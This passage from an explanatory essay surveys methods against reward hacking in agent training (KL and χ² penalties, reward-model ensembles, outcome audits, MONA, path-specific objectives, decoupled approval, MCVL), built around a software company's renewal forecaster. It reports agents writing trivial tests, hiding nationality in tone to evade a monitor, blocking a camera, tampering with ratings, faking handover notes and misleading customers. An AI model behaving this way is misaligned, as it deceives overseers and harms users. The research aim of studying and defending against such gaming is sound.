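where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies each rollout's starting probability by exp(*f*/β), where *f* is the forecast, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

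Suppose a trick reliably raises the forecast by 0.12, and the starting policy uses it in one rollout out of 1,000. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, the trick's odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and it stays rare. If β is 0.02, they rise by a factor of about 400 and the trick appears in 29% of rollouts. The penalty applies equally to good and bad departures from the starting policy. A better configuration that adds only 0.036 to the forecast has its odds multiplied by 1.4 when β is 0.1 and by 6 when β is 0.02. At any penalty strength, the trick's odds rise by a larger factor than the improvement's because the trick raises the forecast more.

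For an agent that works in many steps, this penalty compares the choices the two policies make at each step. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show that this can fail. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy stayed close to the starting policy in its choices, usually giving slightly less insulin, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. They propose comparing the situations the two policies reach as well as their actions. They also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probability, minus 1, instead of the logarithm of the ratio. A behaviour that becomes 100 times as common then contributes 99 to the average instead of 4.6.

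Their theory starts from a proxy reward, such as a forecast, that has a correlation *r* with the true reward under the starting policy. For any new policy,

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [(gain in proxy) / σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)],

where each σ is a standard deviation under the starting policy. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have risen.

In the earlier example of busy first days, the forecast has a correlation of 0.6 with the customer's real chance of renewing. Each account is described by whether the customer finds the software useful and whether the first day was busy. Sending everyone reminders raises the forecast by one standard deviation, with a χ² divergence of 2.125. The formula then allows for a loss of up to 5.5 percentage points in renewals. The better configuration raises renewals by 10 points but the forecast by only 0.3 standard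 deviations, with a divergence of 0.25. The formula still allows for a loss of 3.3 points. A company that accepted only guaranteed gains would therefore adopt neither change. If it gradually weakened the penalty, the reminders would become worthwhile before the better configuration did.

If the description of an account also included the number of reminders, and the starting policy had never sent so many, the divergence would be infinite. The penalty would then rule out the reminders and every useful practice the starting policy had never tried.

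Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in simulators and on a chatbot, where a large reward model supplied the true reward. Higher numbers are better:

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
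| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed training without one. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the usual penalty on actions produced almost no improvement over the starting policy. Comparing situations instead of actions made no difference for the chatbot, because it wrote single replies, but an agent that sets up accounts is more like the simulations than the chatbot. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because they are reported for the penalty strength, β, that gave the highest true reward. The software company would have to wait for renewals to choose β this way.

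### Training against every plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, drop the assumption that one proxy is good enough. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation *r* with the proxy under the starting policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standard deviations of the true reward, the worst case for a policy that raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations is

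*r* × *g* − √((1 − *r*²) × (χ² − *g*²)).

This gives a loss of 5.0 points for the reminders and 2.8 points for the better configuration. These bounds are tighter than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, but they still don't guarantee a gain from either.

In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' method did better than the earlier one in the worst case and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is partly expected, since their method optimises the worst case. A more useful finding is that training the *discriminator* more thoroughly made the earlier method more robust too. The discriminator is a network that estimates how far a policy has moved from the starting policy by learning to tell their behaviour apart. With too little training, it let the agent reach situations the starting policy never visited.

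The developer still has to choose *r*. Liu and colleagues tried several values and used ones between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the environment. The company could estimate *r* from old accounts, but that estimate would be wrong if the log left out something that affects renewals.

### Several forecasters and a cautious reward

Instead of limiting the agent, the company could train several forecasters and give a lower reward when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members of such an *ensemble*. Suppose five forecasters give one rollout 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.94:

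| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Average forecast | 0.670 |
| Lowest forecast | 0.580 |
| Average − λ × variance, with λ = 5 | 0.578 |

The average still pays the agent for fooling one forecaster. The other two rules are *pessimistic*, which means that they lower the reward when it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three come from one formula:

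reward = −β × log(average of exp(−*f*/β)).

A very large β gives the average forecast and a very small one gives the lowest. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The outlier makes the variance rule a poor approximation here. With β at 0.1, the full formula gives 0.62, while the variance rule gives a value below all five forecasts. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, also point out that five forecasters give a very rough estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71%.

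Coste and colleagues used small reward models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and training data with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, both pessimistic rules prevented overoptimisation, and the final true reward was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

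Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found smaller benefits from ensembles of reward models when using real human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members shared the same *pretraining*, the initial general training on text, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In a test on summaries, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

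Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in one set of training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly half of the agent's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members scored these habits highly, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases near their training data but can make the same mistake about cases far from it.

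The selection example from earlier shows how much this matters. When true value and forecast error vary equally, half of a high forecast's apparent advantage is real. Averaging five forecasters with independent errors raises that share to 83%. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the share rises to only 62.5%, and adding more forecasters can't raise it above 67%.

The forecasters share almost all of the error that reminders cause. Five forecasters trained on the same set of old accounts will all learn to forecast about 0.72 after a busy first day, so the lowest forecast is inflated too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a different measure of uncertainty, which is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Using it could lower the forecast for an account with an unusual number of reminders, even when every forecaster is confident, but also for an unusually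 good set-up.

### Correcting one mistake can expose another

Once the company knows that reminders inflate forecasts, it can correct this mistake in the forecaster. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that an agent may respond to this kind of correction by exploiting a different mistake.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for long answers, a common way to correct a reward model's preference for length. These are the averages over four runs without the penalty and four with the strongest one:

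| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty didn't affect confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. This may be because admitting uncertainty takes extra words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

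Suppose that at the software company, reminders add 0.12 to the forecast, an exaggerated handover note adds 0.05 and a better configuration adds 0.036. If the company removes the gain from reminders, exaggeration becomes the behaviour that raises the forecast most. The correction is still worthwhile, but the company has to look for what replaces the reminders. Baldo and colleagues' counselling model likewise developed mostly new habits after they corrected its reward model.

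Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the problem elsewhere or gone too far, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. The same corrected reward can lead to any of these results, depending on the policy that training starts from. Developers therefore need to examine the outputs of policies trained with and without the correction, and measure other behaviors as well as the one they corrected. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

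One correction they retested had reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole benchmark. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer answers.

### How little of this involved a long wait

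In all of these experiments, a reward model, a simulator or an answer key supplied the true result almost immediately. The traffic and glucose simulators include consequences that build up over many steps, but the researchers didn't have to wait months for them. The experiments therefore test whether a defence works against a fixed, imperfect reward, but not how it works when the evidence needed to adjust the defence is a year old.

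Some of the live systems described earlier come closer. Meta trained AdLlama with a penalty for moving away from its starting policy, but its live test didn't include a version without the penalty. Spotify's filter corrected its forecasts over 60 days, but a podcast recommender has few ways to inflate them.

### Random outcome audits

The company can find out how inflated its forecasts are by auditing a sample of accounts. After the agent finishes its work, the company selects, say, 5% of them at random, keeps them out of training and waits to see which customers renew. It then compares the average forecast for those accounts with the share that renewed. The agent must not be able to tell which accounts the company will select, or it could behave well only on those. Accounts that close early or have incomplete logs must stay in the sample, or the agent could improve the audit result by getting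 difficult cases excluded.

If 60% of audited customers renew, the standard error of that percentage is √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*) for *n* accounts:

| Audited accounts | Standard error | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 points |

With 1,000 audits, the company would easily notice that only 60% of accounts renewed when the forecast was 72%. At an audit rate of 5%, it would need to set up 20,000 accounts to get that many audits.

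An average can hide gaming that affects only some accounts. If reminders inflate a tenth of the forecasts by 12 points, the overall gap is 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The company could separately check the roughly 100 audited accounts with many reminders, where a 12-point gap would be about 2.4 standard errors. But it would first have to suspect reminders, and if it tested 20 such habits at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm.

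### Using audits to correct the reward

As with retraining, subtracting the same amount from every forecast won't change what an agent learns under GRPO. The correction has to depend on what happened in each rollout.

The company can estimate how much renewals rise when the forecast rises by one point. They should also rise by one point, and if they rise by less, the company should shrink the differences between forecasts. But this estimate takes a lot of data. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 points, 1,000 audits give a standard error of about 0.31, which isn't precise enough to distinguish reliably between 1 and 0.5. With 10,000 audits, the standard error falls to about 0.1.

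Another option is to return the audited accounts to training with a larger correction. If the company audits a share *q* of accounts, the total reward is

*f* for an account without an audit, and *f* + (*y* − *f*)/*q* for an audited one.

On average, this equals the real outcome *y*, so inflating the forecast no longer raises the agent's average reward. With *q* at 5% and a forecast of 0.72, an audited renewal adds 5.6 to the reward and an audited cancellation subtracts 14.4. These corrections give the reward about 20 times the variance it would have if every account were rewarded on its observed outcome. Detecting a 5-point improvement would then take about 30,000 accounts per option instead of 1,500, with about 1,500 of them audited. The company would save on collecting outcomes but lose the fast learning that made forecasts attractive. A smaller correction would add less noise but let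 the agent keep some of the gain from inflating the forecast.

In either case, the correction arrives a year late, like the results used for retraining. The company could get an earlier warning by having staff check the log against a random sample of new accounts, for example to see whether the data import worked. That would catch false notes but not reminders, which the log records accurately.

Audits also underestimate how inflated a forecast was if it has partly come true, as when extra help from staff halved the gap from 12 points to 6. The company could hide the forecasts of audited accounts from staff. If staff then treated those customers as average, 60% would renew and the full gap would reappear. Hiding forecasts would not reveal that an agent was getting renewals by misleading customers, because the forecast and the recorded outcome would both be high.

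## Removing the reward for influencing people and metrics

Even a perfectly accurate forecaster of renewals would reward an agent for misleading customers, because misled customers do renew. Several training methods therefore try to prevent such influence from affecting the agent's reward, even if nobody notices it.

### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose scoring each of an agent's steps separately. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. A step is a single action, such as sending a message or changing a setting. After each one, an overseer (a person or a model) scores how useful it is likely to be for the rest of the task. At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises

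reward now + expected rewards from all later steps,

while MONA maximises

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivised episode is then one step long.

Suppose the renewal forecaster compares the agent's handover note with a list of import errors. An honest note gets a forecast of 0.62. A note that falsely reports a perfect import gets 0.50, because the list contradicts it. If the agent deletes the list and then writes the false note, the forecast is 0.72. Ordinary training applies the 0.72 to the whole rollout, so it reinforces both the deletion and the note. With MONA, the overseer scores the deletion separately and sees no use for it, and no later reward can change that score.

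Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent gets a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want, through at least two necessary steps. They use the path test to prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result of its step and on the approval, but not on any later state or reward.

### What the experiments found

The MONA paper tests its method in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the code affect the test-writing step.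 The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote the application while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its tone, which the monitor almost never detected. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, and doubtfully for an English one, whom it should reject. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

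The third was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera.

These results show that MONA removes the incentive where the theory predicts. But the two language-model tasks had only two steps each, while setting up an account might take hundreds. The researchers also designed all three environments to contain a multi-step hack, and they told the programming model to write bad solutions because it was otherwise too good at the task for training to improve it.

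*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, shows how much MONA's results depend on the approval. Its reported hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training in the grid and 0% for MONA come from data the original team released, not from new training runs. In Heath's own runs, simple classifiers provided the approval instead of an exact calculation. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

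### Approval is also a forecast

The overseer has to predict whether a step will be useful, so a MONA agent can still gain by making that prediction too optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and under their theorem the agent still has an incentive to control the approval. MONA would not stop a chatbot from flattering the person who rates each reply. In the programming task, the model could still cheat in a single step by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

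They reply that single-step hacking is often easier to detect and prevent. The overseer has only one action to judge, and the agent can't use earlier steps to weaken the check. They call this argument pragmatic, and it holds only if developers make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

The reply is convincing for actions like deleting the error list, but less so for persuasion. The chatbot that lied about a television's resolution did so in one message, and the customer had no way to check it. The people in the persuasion experiments were also very bad at noticing false claims. A MONA overseer who can see the product data or open the account would catch many of these lies, but one who sees only the agent's message is in the same position as the customer. Smaller steps also require more judgements: if a set-up has 200 steps and the company does 100 set-ups a day,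 the overseer has to make 20,000 judgements a day. A model would have to make most of them, and the agent might learn to fool it.

The company also can't simply use its renewal forecaster as the overseer, because the forecaster reads a log of the customer's first day, and MONA's approval must not depend on what happened after the agent's action. In a variant of the loan task, a second, frozen model finished each task, and the researchers used the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone again, because this led the frozen model to make more profitable decisions.

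A forecaster that never sees the first day could still approve of the wrong things. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice a hidden trick and correctly predict that it would earn a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve it. Similarly, if customers whose reports are in a closed format usually renew, an accurate renewal forecaster will approve of closed formats. The company therefore has to ask its overseer whether a step helps the customer, instead of whether the customer will renew. But the billing system doesn't record whether a step helped, so the company would lose its main way of checking the overseer's judgement.

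MONA therefore conflicts with hindsight feedback, which made the shopping chatbots in *RLHS* much more honest. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging actions in advance and using other methods against single-step hacking will be safer for systems more capable than people. For the software company, hindsight would expose false promises but reward dependence. MONA would avoid rewarding dependence if the overseer understood closed formats, but it would not expose false promises that the overseer couldn't check.

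### Ignoring effects that pass through the customer's preferences

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, let the company keep training on long-term results without rewarding certain ways of achieving them. The company chooses a protected variable, such as what the customer wants. It then calculates the reward as if that variable had developed as it would have under some default action, while everything else responds to what the agent actually did.

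Suppose that by default the company's staff set up the software in the ordinary way, and 60% of customers renew. The agent could add a weekly report that gives managers useful information, which would raise renewals by 4 percentage points. The report would also make managers want a number that only this software calculates, which would raise renewals by another 8 points.

| What the agent does | Actual renewal rate | Rate used as the reward |
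|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set-up | 60% | 60% |
| Repairs the data import | 70% | 70% |
| Sends the weekly report | 72% | 64% |
| Sends a report that only persuades | 68% | 60% |

The agent would prefer the weekly report to repairing the import if it were trained on actual renewals. With the path-specific objective, it would prefer the repair and gain nothing from a report that only persuades.

The 64% is hard to find because no customer has ever received the report and kept the preferences they would have had without it. The company can measure the 72% by sending the report to a random group of customers and waiting a year, but it has to infer the 64%, which requires knowing how the report changes preferences and how preferences affect renewals.

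Farquhar and colleagues note that once effects unfold over more than one step, even experiments generally can't identify these quantities without further assumptions. For example, the report might lead staff to use the software more. Heavier use makes the software more valuable to the customer, which should count, but it also changes what the customer wants, which should not. An experiment measures the two effects together. A developer can separate them in a simulator, but only by trusting the simulator's model of the customer.

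Some approximations need less information. The company could assume that customers' preferences stay as they were on the first day, or that they drift as customers' preferences usually do. Either assumption removes the agent's incentive to change preferences, as long as the assumed preferences don't depend on what the agent does. However, the estimated reward may be wrong. If customers would have come to value better data anyway, using their first-day preferences would undervalue an agent that provides it.

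The company also has to name everything it wants to protect. If it protected only customers' preferences, the agent would still have an incentive to build closed-format reports, because those work without changing what customers want. The agent can also still take advantage of changes it didn't cause. In one of the paper's examples, a person blocks the short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, while the path-specific agent takes the long way round. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route. An account agent might have no reason to create a false belief about competitors, but still gain from one the customer already held.

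Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news recommender simulation by Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as the protected variable. Interests changed less than with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still changed, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only if the protected variable is *stable*, meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but say that stability is hard to prove.

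### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

The methods described so far mainly protect the customer or prevent long plans. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses an agent that can interfere with the feedback itself. At each step, the agent's policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor for feedback on the other, and training uses only that feedback.

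Suppose the supervisor would give an honest set-up 0.6 and a tampering one 0.5, but the tampering one changes the rating software so that it adds 0.3 to whatever score the supervisor enters next. If the agent currently tampers half the time, decoupling adds an average of 0.15 to the scores of both actions:

| Action | True approval | Score when the agent asks about the action it took | Average score with decoupling |
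|---|---|---|---|
| Honest set-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Tampering set-up | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Ordinary training therefore reinforces tampering, while decoupled training reinforces honesty. The supervisor doesn't have to notice the tampering or even know that it's possible.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. If the changed software adds 0.3 only when the question is about tampering, the average score for tampering is 0.5 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is how often the agent tampers. Training still discourages tampering while it is rare, but reinforces it once *p* exceeds one third. Persuading the supervisor that closed formats are good for customers would also break the assumption, but putting the supervisor in a generous mood wouldn't.

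The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term value before anyone has tried it. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. But the experiments used an artificial approval signal that met this requirement by design. The software company couldn't use renewals as feedback, because a set-up that nobody carried out has no renewal.

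### Judging changes by the current reward

An agent can also tamper with the rule that computes its reward. The usual defence is *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which the agent evaluates its plans with the current rule. Everitt and colleagues analysed this defence in their work on reward tampering. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, a plan to make rocks valuable and then deliver them still scores −1 per rock under the current rule, so the agent has no reason to change the rocks' value.

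This requires an agent that can predict the results of its plans and score them with a protected copy of the rule. It doesn't remove the incentive to fake inputs, since a plan to forge a renewal still scores 1 under the current rule. It also assumes that changing the reward function doesn't directly change anything else, which is reasonable when the function is a line of code but not when it is people's preferences, as with the recommender's users. An agent that judges a whole year by today's rule might also have a reason to stop the company from correcting that rule.

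Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn this idea into a filter on what an agent learns. The method, MCVL, starts by training a reward model and a value function, which estimates later rewards, on experience without any hacking. When a new experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the prediction, MCVL

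1. trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates;
2. predicts how each copy would behave, and scores that behaviour with the current reward model and value function;
3. keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

For example, an agent has to move a box up, but it gets a false bonus of 5 points for pressing a button that moves the box down. The copy of the agent that learns from the bonus keeps going back to the button. The current reward model doesn't reward this, so the copy scores lower and the agent never learns from the bonus.

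If the score is always within ε of the true value, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true value by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If scores are accurate to within 3 percentage points of the true renewal rate, a single experience could still lower that rate by up to 6 points.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid tasks and three simulated robots. The ordinary agents learned to exploit false rewards, while the MCVL agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the grid tasks, they checked whether a penalty for moving away from a safe policy, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, could have favoured the right behaviour. Often no penalty strength worked, because any penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevented the agent from improving on the safe policy.

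Training on the initial reward model, without updating it or filtering anything, did nearly as well as MCVL. It matched the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, where a supervisor was sometimes absent, it failed badly, unlike MCVL. In the last, a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL worked only because the researchers gave it a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect.

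MCVL made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, and using it on renewals would be much harder. A recorded renewal is either 1 or 0, so it differs greatly from a forecast of 0.6 even when nothing is wrong. Almost every account would trigger the check, which would mean training two copies of a language model and simulating a year of customer behaviour for each. The filter would also accept anything the initial model overvalued. If that model had learned from old accounts that busy first days lead to renewals, learning to send reminders would raise the score. MCVL is better suited to catching new exploits that the model doesn't already value, such as forged billing records.

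### What each method gives up

| Method | What the company needs | Long-term performance it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Good strategies the overseer doesn't understand |
| Path-specific objectives | A causal model of the protected variable | All renewals gained through that variable, including legitimate ones |
| Decoupled approval | Accurate advance approval, and tampering that affects all scores equally | Anything the supervisor undervalues |
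| Current-reward-function optimisation | An agent that plans, and a protected copy of the current rule | Little if the current rule is right |
| MCVL | Experience without hacking, a way to simulate behaviour and extra computing power | Good strategies the current model scores too low |

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate how MONA can limit performance with the Go program AlphaGo, whose "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. In theory, MONA can still improve on people. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, the agent does at least as well as that expert. If the approval reflects the best possible play, the agent loses no performance, but real approval will fall short of this. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the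 time because they considered those systems too weak and too limited in their use to justify the lost performance. Agents have since become much more capable, which weakens that reason for waiting.

In the renewal example, who loses depends on what the agent stops doing. Suppose the company has 1,000 customers who each pay $10,000 a year, and closed-format reports raise renewals by 12 points. If the agent doesn't build them, the company loses 120 renewals, or $1.2 million a year, but the customers gain because they can leave for a better product. If the overseer instead rejects an unusual setup that would have made the software more useful, the company loses renewals and its customers get a worse service.

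The company therefore pays for protection that mostly benefits its customers. They can't easily tell how it trained its agent, so they may not pay extra for that protection. A competitor that trains on renewals would keep the $1.2 million. If the company buys its agent from an AI developer instead, it might choose between products by comparing renewals in a live test. That test would favour an agent that makes customers dependent over one trained with MONA.
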